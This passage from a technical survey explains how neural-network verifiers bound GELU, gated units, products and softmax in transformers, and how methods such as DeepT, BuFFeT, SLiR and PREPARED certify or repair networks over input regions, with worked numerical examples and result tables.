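$$\frac{z}{2} \ \le\ \mathrm{GELU}(z) \ \le\ \frac{z}{2} + 0.35.$$

GELU is easier to enclose than ReLU on this interval, because any two lines enclosing ReLU must be at least 0.5 apart at zero. Away from zero, ReLU is easier to enclose because it is exactly linear, but two lines less than 0.01 apart can still enclose GELU between 2 and 3. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) automates the construction of such lines for GELU and many other functions.

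GELU's slope stays between about −0.13 and 1.13, whereas the slope of layer normalization can reach hundreds or more and that of standard attention has no global limit. Those two operations also combine many numbers that vary together, and bounding each number separately discards the relationships between them. GELU is therefore the mildest obstacle of the three, although a transformer contains many GELU neurons and their errors can accumulate.

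### Gated units multiply two varying quantities

Most recent language models use SwiGLU instead. Each hidden unit computes

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot h,$$

where $h$ is the vector entering the feed-forward network. SiLU is no harder to handle than GELU. Its minimum is about −0.28, near $z = -1.28$, and it never falls more than 0.28 below ReLU. The multiplication by $u$ causes the difficulty.

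If $g = x$ and $u = 2 - x$, with $x$ between 0 and 2, the gated output $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ is 0 at both ends and about 0.73 at $x = 1$. Replacing SiLU with ReLU still gives a curve, $x(2-x)$, which rises to 1 at $x = 1$.

Attention has the same problem when it multiplies an attention weight by a value. In the example, SiLU alone can reach 1.76 and $u$ alone can reach 2, so a method that bounds them separately must allow outputs up to 3.52. The true maximum is about 0.74, because the gate is large only when $u$ is small.

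The product also lacks the two properties that make GELU easy to bound, a fixed maximum distance from ReLU and a bounded slope. Replacing SiLU with ReLU can change a unit's output by up to $0.28|u|$, and the size of $u$ depends on the inputs and on weights that the repair may edit. If $g$ and $u$ both equal $x$, the output is close to $x^2$ for large $x$, and its slope is close to $2x$, which grows without limit.

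Gated units are still simpler than attention. Each one uses a single token, and no shared denominator links the units.

At a single input, gating makes exact repair slightly more flexible. If the gate matrix and everything before it stay fixed, the SiLU values are constants and the block's output is linear in $W_{\text{up}}$. A linear program can therefore edit either $W_{\text{up}}$ or $W_{\text{down}}$ exactly, whereas in a GELU block it can edit only the second matrix. The earlier result for models with a final RMSNorm and a bias-free output head also extends to $W_{\text{up}}$ in the last block, which a linear program can repair so that the right token scores at least as high as the competing tokens. Editing $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ together would bring back products of unknowns, and editing $W_{\text{gate}}$ would put the unknowns inside SiLU.

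### The cost of switching to ReLU

Several groups have replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU in trained networks, mainly to make them faster, because ReLU outputs exact zeros that let software skip part of the computation. Their results also indicate what it would take to prepare a network for repair.

*Bug or Feature²* switched three image classifiers from GELU to ReLU and fine-tuned each for one epoch. It also compared small GPT-style language models trained from scratch with each activation function. Lomeli and colleagues trained a gated language model of 0.81 billion parameters with SiLU on about 80 tokens per parameter, then switched it to ReLU and trained it on about 100 more tokens per parameter. They compared it with a SiLU model that received the same extra training.

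| Network | How ReLU was introduced | Measure | GELU or SiLU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected classifier | Switch, one epoch | Accuracy | 51.49% | 51.55% |
| ResNet | Switch, one epoch | Accuracy | 94.03% | 93.05% |
| MaxViT-Tiny, an image transformer | Switch, one epoch | Accuracy | 70.30% | 70.15% |
| GPT-nano, 124 million parameters | From scratch | Loss | 3.260 | 3.290 |
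| Gated model, 0.81 billion parameters | Switch, long retraining | Loss | 2.145 | 2.159 |

The last difference means the ReLU model gives the right token about 1.4% less probability on average. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) also found little difference between 1.5-billion-parameter models trained separately with the two functions. Their losses were about equal, and SiLU scored slightly higher on test tasks. Switching to ReLU late in training may be better than using it from the start. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), models that began with SiLU and finished with ReLU clearly outperformed models trained only with ReLU.

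*Bug or Feature²* offers an explanation for why replacing GELU with ReLU did little harm in the image classifiers. Between 58% and 71% of the inputs to their GELU neurons were already negative, and GELU turned many of these into values near zero. ReLU sets them to exactly zero, which leaves little for fine-tuning to correct.

Without retraining, however, the replacement badly damages the model. Lomeli and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B, an openly available language model, using a function they call R-S+, which equals 0 for negative inputs and SiLU for positive ones. R-S+ differs from SiLU by at most 0.28, yet the loss jumped from 1.711 to 10.256, which means the typical probability of the right token fell from about 18% to 0.004%. Each small change is multiplied by $u$, and the effects build up from layer to layer. After 1,250 training steps with R-S+, the loss was back down to 1.724.

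Longer retraining itself lowered some of Qwen3's scores. When Lomeli and colleagues kept SiLU and only continued training on their own data, the model's average score on three tests of knowledge and common sense fell from 71.8 to 63.3. Compared with that retrained model, the R-S+ version scored 1.0 point higher on these tests and 0.4 points lower on twelve others. Anyone without the original training data could therefore lose more from the retraining than from the new activation function. This experiment did not measure how plain ReLU would affect Qwen3's scores.

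### What ReLU restores for repair

Replacing GELU with ReLU makes a feed-forward network without a gate piecewise linear. For a single input, a repair tool can then hold the set of active neurons fixed and use a linear program to edit the first weight matrix as well as the second. The tool can also repair the feed-forward network over a polytope of its own inputs, but not over a polytope of inputs to the whole transformer, because attention and normalization bend that polytope before it reaches the feed-forward network.

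Using ReLU as the activation in a gated block helps only with point repair. If the set of active units is held fixed, a linear program can edit any one of the three weight matrices, including $W_{\text{gate}}$. Over a region, the output is still quadratic in the input wherever a gate unit is active. R-S+ helps less than ReLU because it is still curved for positive inputs.

Applying ReLU to both $g$ and $u$ still leaves the product $gu$ wherever both are positive. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes TurboSparse, a method that uses this design and recovers most of the original performance through further training. Exact region repair would require removing the gate altogether, and none of these experiments measured how much performance a trained model would lose as a result.

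## Bounding a transformer whose weights are fixed

Bound propagation leaves the transformer unchanged, whereas switching to ReLU or removing normalization alters the model before repair begins. It encloses each curved operation between simpler bounds. Researchers developed it for verification, where the weights are constants. Given a range of inputs, a verifier computes sound bounds on each layer's output, and from these a lower bound on the margin between the correct label and each rival. If all these lower bounds are positive, the model assigns the correct label to every input in the range.

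The simplest version, interval bound propagation, records only a lowest and a highest value for each number. It is fast, but it ignores how the numbers depend on one another. Take

$$y = \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(x/2), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

The first term lies between −0.17 and 0.84 and the second between −0.15 and 0.35, so the interval bounds on $y$ run from −0.52 to 1.00. The true range is only about −0.05 to 0.50, because both terms depend on the same $x$ and tend to rise and fall together. The two main techniques for transformers, linear bounds and zonotopes, preserve part of this dependence.

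### Linear bounds carried backwards

Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers by enclosing each curved function between two lines. For GELU between −1 and 1, these can be $z/2$ below and $z/2 + 0.342$ above, the same lines as in the previous section, where the constant was rounded up to 0.35. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the lower line stays the same and the upper line drops to $z/2 + 0.096$.

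The verifier then works backwards from the output, replacing each term with one of its lines. For an upper bound on $y$, it uses the upper line of the first term and the lower line of the second, which has a minus sign. For a lower bound it does the opposite:

$$\frac{x}{4} - 0.096 \ \le\ y \ \le\ \frac{x}{4} + 0.342.$$

It then inserts the range of $x$, which gives −0.35 to 0.59. This is tighter than the interval result because $x/2$ and $-x/4$ partly cancel before this step.

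In a deep network, the verifier repeats the substitution until the bounds are linear functions of the input. At each linear layer it multiplies the coefficients by the weight matrix, and at each curved function it uses the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign. If a word vector can move a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$, the final linear expression can change by at most $\varepsilon$ times the length of its coefficient vector.

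The feed-forward layers in Shi and colleagues' models used ReLU, but the same method works for smooth functions. Tanh is convex below zero and concave above it, so when the input range contains zero, they draw a line through one endpoint that is tangent to the curve at another point, which they find by binary search.

### Products and the softmax

Attention also multiplies quantities that both vary, such as an entry of a query and an entry of a key. Suppose that $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $u_y - y$ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Expanding that product gives an upper bound on $xy$, and the same argument with $x - l_x$ and $y - l_y$ gives a lower one:

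$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \ \le\ xy \ \le\ u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Both bounds are planes. Shi and colleagues prove that no plane is closer to the product on average over the rectangle of possible values.

For example, let $x$ lie between 1 and 3 and let $y = 5 - x$, so $y$ lies between 2 and 4. The product $xy$ ranges from 4 to 6.25, but interval arithmetic gives bounds of 2 and 12. Substituting $5 - x$ for $y$ turns the lower plane into $x + 3$, which is at least 4, and the upper plane into $3x + 1$, which is at most 10.

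To bound the softmax, the verifier first bounds each exponential between two lines. It then adds these bounds to bound the denominator, bounds the denominator's reciprocal, and multiplies the reciprocal by the exponential in the numerator. The lower line for each exponential must stay positive, because otherwise the lower bound on the denominator could reach zero. A tangent to $e^s$ stays positive only if it touches the curve at a score less than 1 above the bottom of the range. For scores between −1 and 3, it has to touch below 0. A tangent that touches just below 0 gives a lower bound of about 4 at a score of 3, while $e^3$ is about 20.

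The bounds also loosen because the exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose one token has a score of 0 and another has a score $t$ between −1 and 1. The second token's attention weight never exceeds 0.73, but the steps above give an upper bound of about 1.87, even with exact ranges for every intermediate quantity. No attention weight can exceed 1.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{s_i}$ avoids the repetition:

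$$p_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{s_j - s_i}}.$$

In the example, $t$ now appears only once, and the same kinds of lines give an upper bound of 0.80. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) encloses the softmax between curved bounds and uses their tangent planes as linear bounds. On three small attention networks that classify handwritten digits, verification with these planes succeeded for a significantly larger share of 500 test images than with the earlier linear bounds.

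Carrying bounds backwards through attention is slow because every output token depends on every input token. Shi and colleagues therefore carry the bounds forwards through each attention layer, as linear functions of only the words that may change, and backwards through everything else. For $n$ tokens and $m$ layers of operations, this reduces the number of coefficient matrices from order $m^2n^2$ to order $m^2n$.

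On reduced-size classifiers of Yelp restaurant reviews, the mixed method took 26 seconds and certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.946. A fully backward pass took 140 seconds and certified 0.947, while a fully forward pass took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each number as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes this geometrically as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. Two numbers that share a noise term vary together, so the zonotope records their dependence. A linear layer only recombines the coefficients and loses no precision.

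A curved function does cause a loss. *PaRoT* (2020) encloses its graph in the parallelogram with the smallest area. If the function bends only one way, two sides of the parallelogram have the slope of the line through the endpoints. For GELU between −1 and 1, that slope is 1/2 and the parallelogram is 0.342 high, so the zonotope records

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = \frac{x}{2} + 0.171 + 0.171\,e_1,$$

where $e_1$ is a new noise term that stands for the approximation error. Applying this to both terms of $\mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(x/2)$ gives a range of −0.35 to 0.59, the same as the linear bounds above, whose upper and lower lines also happened to be parallel.

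Zonotopes add exactly, but, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes, they can only approximate multiplication. In the earlier product, $x = 2 + e$ and $y = 3 - e$, so

$$xy = 6 + e - e^2.$$

A zonotope cannot contain an $e^2$ term, but $e^2$ lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier can replace it with $0.5 + 0.5e'$, where $e'$ is a new noise term. This gives a range of 4 to 7, compared with 4 to 10 for the two planes.

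Zonotopes give looser bounds when the factors vary independently. If $x = 2 + e_1$ and $y = 3 + e_2$, the product is $6 + 3e_1 + 2e_2 + e_1e_2$. Replacing $e_1e_2$ with a separate noise term gives a range of 0 to 12, although the product is never below 2.

DeepT, a verifier by Bonaert and colleagues, applies zonotopes to transformers. An ordinary zonotope starts from a box of inputs, where each number varies separately. DeepT's "Multi-norm Zonotope" can also start from a ball, which limits the total size of the changes to a word vector. Each approximation adds a noise term, so the expressions grow with depth. According to Liao and colleagues, DeepT reduces the number of noise terms to save time.

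### Attention weights that sum to one

Bounding the attention weights separately loses the fact that they sum to 1. Suppose that three weights each lie between 0.2 and 0.5 and that all three values equal 1. The output is

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1,$$

whatever the individual weights are. Independent intervals allow the output to range from 0.6 to 1.5.

Liao and colleagues report that DeepT constrains the softmax outputs to sum to 1 in addition to bounding them. The simplest way to use this constraint is to replace $p_3$ with $1 - p_1 - p_2$, which makes the output in the example exactly 1.

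The constraint also helps when the values differ. With values 1, 2 and 3, independent intervals give an output between 1.2 and 3.0. After the substitution, the output is $3 - 2p_1 - p_2$, which lies between 1.5 and 2.4. The true range is 1.7 to 2.3. The bounds are still loose because the substitution drops the limits of 0.2 and 0.5 on $p_3$.

### How much DeepT improves on linear bounds

Bonaert and colleagues' 28-fold increase in average certified radius may overstate the advantage of zonotopes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is considerably more efficient than Shi and colleagues' backward method but does not give better verification results. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different versions of Shi and colleagues' method, some of which give up tightness for speed.

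Theory also favours linear bounds over zonotopes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, ranks linear bounds as tighter when both methods start from the same ranges for the intermediate layers. Linear bounds can use different slopes above and below a curve, while a zonotope must use the same slope for both.

DeepT extended what verifiers could cover. Bonaert and colleagues used it to certify long texts in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. But *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that guarantees about distances between word vectors cover only substitutions, not inserted, deleted or swapped words.

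### Choosing the bounds to suit the question

A rectangle of values allows a second upper plane for a product, $l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$. Each plane is exact at three of the rectangle's corners and too high at the fourth. In the example with $y = 5 - x$, the second plane becomes $9 - x$ and gives an upper bound of 8, while the first gave 10. Any weighted average of two valid upper bounds is also valid, and here a mixture works better than either plane:

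$$\tfrac14(3x+1) + \tfrac34(9-x) = 7.$$

Two recent verifiers use such mixtures. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* introduces BuFFeT, which tunes the proportions by gradient descent. This raises the proven lower bound on the margin, and BuFFeT stops tuning once that bound is positive.

Huang and colleagues explain why tuning the mixture of the two planes helps, even though all mixtures are equally close to the product on average. Verification depends on the error at the input where the margin is smallest, and a bound that is good on average may be poor there. They also test a second family of planes, made from the tangents to a curved bound. They report that their approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods could not.

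Kern and colleagues apply the same idea to activation functions. Their method, SLiR, first picks any slope $m$ for the upper line and then moves the line up just far enough to stay above the function $f$:

$$b(m) = \max_{l \le x \le u}\,\big(f(x) - mx\big).$$

The line $mx + b(m)$ is sound for every slope, so the verifier can tune $m$ without proving soundness again at each step. The lower line works the same way, with a minimum in place of the maximum. When no formula gives the maximum, SLiR first encloses the function between two piecewise-linear functions and computes the maximum from those.

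In the GELU example, a slope of 1/2 for the first term's lower line gave a lower bound of −0.35 on $y$. With a slope of 1/4, the lower line becomes $x/4 - 0.040$. Subtracting $x/4 + 0.096$ then cancels $x$ and raises the lower bound to −0.14, much closer to the true minimum of −0.05.

SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as the best existing methods. It also makes new activation functions easier to support. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN, a leading verifier. SLiR handles only functions of one number, such as GELU, so a transformer verifier would still need separate bounds for the products in attention.

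### How certified radii shrink with depth

Shi and colleagues tested networks with one to three layers, four attention heads and 256 numbers per token. These are the same networks without division that appear in the section on layer normalization, so the linear-bound radii for one and two layers are the same as there. The table gives average Euclidean radii over ten test sentences when one word may change. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest replacement word that changes the label, an upper bound on the true radius.

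| Data and number of layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

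Each extra layer divides the interval radius by at least 300, which makes intervals useless for transformers of any depth. It divides the radius from linear bounds by only 1.4 to 3.2. The distance to the nearest label-changing word hardly varies with depth, so most of the decline probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. That distance is imperfect evidence because a point between two words might change the label at a smaller distance.

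Letting two words change reduces the radii further. On Yelp, the average radius was then 0.290 with one layer and 0.035 with three, although these tests used shorter sentences. Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

Tuned bounds help most in deeper networks, where there are more errors to reduce. BuFFeT was tested on 1,400 verification tasks across ten models. With one layer, BuFFeT certified about the same radii as Shi and colleagues' method. With six layers, its radii were up to 3.6 times larger, and on TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers, they were up to about 2.7 times larger. These are the best individual cases, so the typical gain was smaller. TinyBERT uses vectors of 312 numbers, less than half the 768 in GPT-2 small, and the version in these tests used ReLU.

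### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning can only improve bounds up to a limit. Consider a ReLU neuron whose input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$. The smallest convex set that contains this part of its graph is a triangle. The output is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most

$$\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

A linear program can impose all three conditions on every neuron at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that the tightness of this triangle limited every fast bound-propagation verifier at the time. It credits Salman and colleagues with identifying this limit, the convex relaxation barrier, and showing that it can severely reduce how much such verifiers prove.

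The triangle is the best possible enclosure if the verifier knows only the range of $z$. Looking at the neuron's separate inputs can give a better one. Take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle gives $y \le (x_1 + x_2)/2$. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ this allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. But $x_1$ is never more than 1, so $y$ can never exceed $x_2$, and this inequality gives the exact answer at that point.

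Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive all the inequalities of this kind. A neuron may need exponentially many of them, but their algorithm finds a violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast verifier proved more properties than any method restricted to the triangle could.

Their work concerns ReLU networks, but elementary algebra gives a similar limit for the products in attention. In the example with $y = 5 - x$, the best mixture of planes gave an upper bound of 7, while the true maximum is 6.25. No other plane can give a tighter bound. The product is 2 at the rectangle's corner $(1, 2)$ and 12 at $(3, 4)$, so a plane that lies on or above the product at both corners must be at least 7 at their midpoint, $(2, 3)$. That midpoint satisfies $y = 5 - x$, so the verifier cannot exclude it.

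To get below 7, a verifier must use the link between $x$ and $y$ while constructing the bound, not just afterwards. The constraint that attention weights sum to 1 also helps because it links quantities that a verifier would otherwise bound separately.

### Splitting the range

Branch and bound also gets past the limit, by splitting a range into parts and bounding each part separately. Splitting the example at $x = 2$ gives best upper bounds of 6 on the left half and 6.5 on the right, so the overall bound falls from 7 to 6.5.

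For a ReLU neuron, one split at zero removes the error, because the function is linear on each side. For GELU or a product, splitting only reduces the error. The average distance between a product and its best plane is the half-width of one range times the half-width of the other, so halving both ranges divides the error by four.

Each split can double the number of cases, which limits how far this approach can scale. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would. According to Huang and colleagues, exact methods cannot yet handle transformers the size of BERT.

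### Why these bounds do not produce a repair

Replacing the constant weights with unknowns breaks bound propagation in two places.

When the weights are fixed, the verifier can choose between GELU's upper and lower bounding lines. To bound $w\,\mathrm{GELU}(x)$ from above, it uses the upper line if $w$ is positive and the lower line if $w$ is negative. If the repair may change the sign of $w$, the verifier cannot choose the line in advance. If the repair edits several layers, carrying the bounds backwards also reintroduces products of unknown weights.

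The lines themselves also depend on the weights. The line through a function's endpoints has slope $(f(u)-f(l))/(u-l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the limits on the neuron's input, and those limits depend on the earlier weights. Editing even a single early layer therefore changes the lines for every curved function after it, usually in a nonlinear way.

One could instead limit how far the weights may move and calculate ranges wide enough for every permitted repair. The ranges would be constants again, but they quickly become very wide. Suppose a GELU neuron has 768 inputs between −1 and 1, and their weighted sum currently lies between −1 and 1. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, the sum can range from about −78 to 78. The upper line for GELU is then at about 39 when the sum is zero, where the true output is 0.

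Attention is more sensitive because its errors multiply. GPT-2 small computes each attention score by adding 64 products of query and key entries and dividing by 8. If every entry can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the upper bound on the score is too high by 0.08 on average. If every entry can vary by 2, the average excess is 32, which the exponential in the softmax turns into a factor of about $8 \times 10^{13}$.

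Once a repair method has proposed specific weights, bound propagation can still check them as it would those of any other network. It can also guide the search for weights. Li and colleagues describe methods that include verification bounds in the training objective, which pushes the network towards weights that a verifier can certify. This often works in practice, but training is not guaranteed to reach such weights, and a repair may exist even if training fails to find one.

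The bounds also remain valid for any early layers that a repair leaves unchanged. The output ranges of these layers are constants, which a repair method can use as the input ranges of the layers it edits. Tao and Thakur's PREPARED, which keeps the edited weights as unknowns, uses DeepT.

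## Parametric linear relaxation: bounds that keep the weights as unknowns

PREPARED bounds the layers it edits with linear inequalities in which the weights are still unknowns. Solving a linear program can then find the weights and prove that the requirement holds in a single step. Tao and Thakur call such a set of inequalities a parametric linear relaxation.

The definition starts with ranges of inputs. Suppose each input of a network lies between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, and each output has to lie between two given numbers. A parametric linear relaxation is a set of linear inequalities in the weights and two further unknowns, $\underline{y}$ and $\overline{y}$. Whenever the inequalities hold, every input in the range must produce an output between $\underline{y}$ and $\overline{y}$. The number of inequalities may grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

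PREPARED adds the condition that $\underline{y}$ and $\overline{y}$ lie within the required limits and minimises the change in the weights. Tao and Thakur prove that this takes polynomial time and that every solution is a valid repair. The inequalities may exclude some valid repairs, so PREPARED is sound but not complete.

### One weight times one input

Take a single product $wx$, where $x$ lies between 1 and 3 and $w$ is unknown. Its largest value is $3w$ if $w$ is positive and $w$ if $w$ is negative, so it is always the larger of the two. The numbers $\overline{v}$ and $\underline{v}$ are therefore valid upper and lower bounds exactly when

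$$\overline{v} \ge w, \quad \overline{v} \ge 3w, \qquad \underline{v} \le w, \quad \underline{v} \le 3w.$$

For $w = 2$, the tightest bounds that satisfy these inequalities are 2 and 6. For $w = -2$ they are −6 and −2, and for $w = 0$ both are 0. In each case they match the true range of $wx$.

The planes that verifiers use for products are looser because verifiers treat $w$ as a second input with a constant range. If $w$ is between −2 and 2, the two upper planes allow the product to reach 2 when $w = 0$ and $x = 2$.

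A neuron adds up many such products and a bias $b$. Its inputs vary independently within a box, so its largest output is the sum of the largest terms:

$$\overline{y} = \sum_i \overline{v}_i + b.$$

The lower bound works the same way, and both bounds are exact. A layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs needs $4mn$ inequalities and $2n$ equations. For one output and a 784-pixel image, that is 3,136 inequalities, far fewer than the vertices that APRNN would have to list.

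### Activation functions with an unknown range

After an edited layer, the limits $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ on an activation function's input are unknowns too, so PREPARED needs inequalities that hold for any range. The table gives them for the four functions that Tao and Thakur cover. The decimals are rounded and depend on the chosen tangent points, which are ±0.5 for tanh, ±1 for sigmoid and −1 for ELU.

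| Function | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\overline{y} \ge \overline{x}$ and $\overline{y} \ge 0$ | $\underline{y} = c\,\underline{x}$, with a constant $c$ from 0 to 1 |
| Tanh | $\overline{y} \ge 0.786\,\overline{x} + 0.069$ and $\overline{y} \ge -0.804$ | $\underline{y} \le 0.786\,\underline{x} - 0.069$ and $\underline{y} \le 0.804$ |
| Sigmoid | $\overline{y} \ge 0.197\,\overline{x} + 0.535$ and $\overline{y} \ge 0.098$ | $\underline{y} \le 0.197\,\underline{x} + 0.465$ and $\underline{y} \le 0.902$ |
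| ELU | $\overline{y} \ge \overline{x}$ and $\overline{y} \ge 0$ | $\underline{y} \le 0.368\,\underline{x} - 0.264$ |

ReLU never decreases, so its largest output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(\overline{x})$, and the two upper inequalities express this exactly. A valid lower bound must satisfy $\underline{y} \le \underline{x}$ or $\underline{y} \le 0$, and a linear program cannot express "or". PREPARED instead uses a line with a slope $c$ fixed in advance. With $c = 1$, the bound is exact when $\underline{x}$ is positive, but when $\underline{x} = -5$ it is −5, while the smallest output is 0. With $c = 0$, the bound is always 0, which is exact for negative $\underline{x}$ and too low for positive $\underline{x}$.

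Tanh curves upwards below zero and downwards above it. For the upper bound, Tao and Thakur take a line tangent to the curve at a point above zero and follow it down to where it crosses the curve below zero. To the left of that crossing, the bound is flat. In the table, the tangent point is 0.5 and the crossing is near −1.11. The bound is exact at $\overline{x} = 0.5$, but at $\overline{x} = 2$ it is about 1.64, even though tanh never exceeds 1. A tangent point further from zero gives a flatter line, which is tighter for large inputs and looser near zero.

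Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, has the same S shape and the same construction. The PREPARED software does not implement it, so Tao and Thakur left two sets of benchmarks out of their experiments.

ELU equals $x$ for positive inputs and $\alpha(e^x - 1)$ for negative ones. It never exceeds ReLU, so ReLU's upper bound also works for ELU. The lower bound is a tangent, and the proof that it is sound assumes that ELU is convex. Tao and Thakur allow any positive $\alpha$, but ELU is convex only if $\alpha \le 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, the tangent at −0.1 reaches about 1.8 at $x = 1$, where ELU is only 1, so the tangent is not a lower bound. The table uses the usual choice, $\alpha = 1$, for which the bound is sound.

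### Joining the layers, and why later weights stay fixed

PREPARED bounds a whole network by using each layer's output limits as the next layer's input limits and putting all the inequalities into one linear program. The combination is sound if every layer's inequalities are sound.

The input bounds of the second linear layer are unknowns, so if its weights could also change, the upper bound on its output would involve $w\,\overline{x}$, a product of two unknowns. Tao and Thakur therefore freeze the weights of every linear layer after the first edited one. The biases of these layers stay editable because nothing multiplies them. A frozen weight also has a known sign, so its term is largest at $\overline{x}$ if the weight is positive and at $\underline{x}$ if it is negative. APRNN is also restricted to editing one layer of weights and all later biases.

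An invented example shows the complete program. The network is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x + b_2) + d,$$

with $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$ and all biases equal to 0. For $x$ between 0 and 1 it computes $y = x$. Suppose that $y$ must be at most 0.8. Let $p$ be an upper bound on the first neuron's input and $r$ an upper bound on its output. Let $q$ and $s$ be lower bounds on the second neuron's input and output. The program minimises the total change in the parameters subject to

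$$p \ge b_1, \quad p \ge w_1 + b_1, \qquad q \le b_2, \quad q \le w_2 + b_2,$$

$$r \ge p, \quad r \ge 0, \qquad s = cq, \qquad r - s + d \le 0.8.$$

Before any change, the tightest bounds are $r = 2$ and $s = 0$, so the program allows an output of 2. It has to lower this by 1.2, for example by reducing $w_1$ from 2 to 0.8. The true maximum is 1, so reducing $w_1$ to 1.8 would be enough. The smallest repair PREPARED can find is therefore six times as large as necessary. The program allows the first neuron to be at its maximum while the second is at its minimum, but the first happens only at $x = 1$ and the second only at $x = 0$.

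Within the edited layers, PREPARED in effect performs interval bound propagation with the weights as unknowns. Interval bounds loosen quickly with depth, so the method is best suited to editing a few layers near the output.

### The frozen prefix

For larger networks, Tao and Thakur choose a layer $k$ and leave the earlier layers unchanged. An ordinary verifier bounds the output of those earlier layers over the given set of inputs, which may be any polytope the verifier can handle. Because these bounds are constants, the weights of layer $k$ can be unknowns in the linear program. The program's size depends only on the layers from $k$ onwards.

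To enforce a requirement $A y \le b$ on the outputs, the linear program replaces each output with its upper limit where its coefficient is positive and its lower limit where its coefficient is negative. Repairing the network on several input sets at once requires separate limits for each set, all depending on the same weights. If a requirement allows alternatives, such as either of two advisories from a collision-avoidance network, PREPARED uses a mixed-integer program instead.

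Tao and Thakur give no relaxation for softmax, layer normalization or GELU. PREPARED can therefore repair a transformer only if all of these operations lie in the frozen prefix, where the verifier treats the weights as constants. The BERT experiments used DeepT as the verifier. Tao and Thakur tried edits starting as far back as the third-to-last layer, but their reported results come from editing only the last layer.

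Even the third-last layer was probably outside the transformer blocks. According to *MOAI* (2026), BERT's classifier applies a linear layer and tanh to the first token's vector from the last block, then passes the result to a final classification layer. Tao and Thakur count an activation function as a separate layer, so the last three layers would be linear, tanh and linear, all of which PREPARED supports. The experiments produced guarantees for the behaviour of a complete transformer over regions of inputs, but they do not show that the method can repair attention or feed-forward weights.

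### What the box leaves out

When PREPARED edits only the last layer, its bounds on each score are exact for the box of ranges that the verifier supplies. That box is too large because PREPARED keeps only the separate ranges from DeepT's zonotope and discards the links between them, so the repair can still be larger than necessary.

Suppose the last layer receives $h_1 = 2 + e$ and $h_2 = 3 - e$, where the noise term $e$ lies between −1 and 1. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is always 5, but the ranges alone allow anything from 3 to 7. A linear program could use the zonotope directly. A score with unknown weights is

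$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = 2w_1 + 3w_2 + (w_1 - w_2)\,e,$$

and its largest value is $2w_1 + 3w_2 + t$, where $t$ is the smallest number with $t \ge w_1 - w_2$ and $t \ge w_2 - w_1$. Each noise term needs two inequalities of this kind, and the bound is exact for the zonotope. This is an observation from the algebra, and Tao and Thakur do not propose it.

PREPARED's definition also bounds each score separately, although a classifier only needs one score to exceed another. If $h$ lies between 1 and 3 and the two scores are $2h$ and $h$, the first is always larger by at least 1. But if we bound them separately, we only know that the first is at least 2 and the second is at most 3, which doesn't prove that the first is larger. For an edit to the last layer, the program could treat the difference between the two scores as a single neuron, since that neuron's weights are linear in the unknowns.

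### ProF: a polytope in place of the box

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a method that deals with the looseness of the box. ProF is meant to make a network give the same prediction to people who differ only in a protected attribute such as gender, race or age. The requirement covers every variation of these attributes for each person in the repair set. Some versions also let another attribute, such as weekly working hours, vary slightly.

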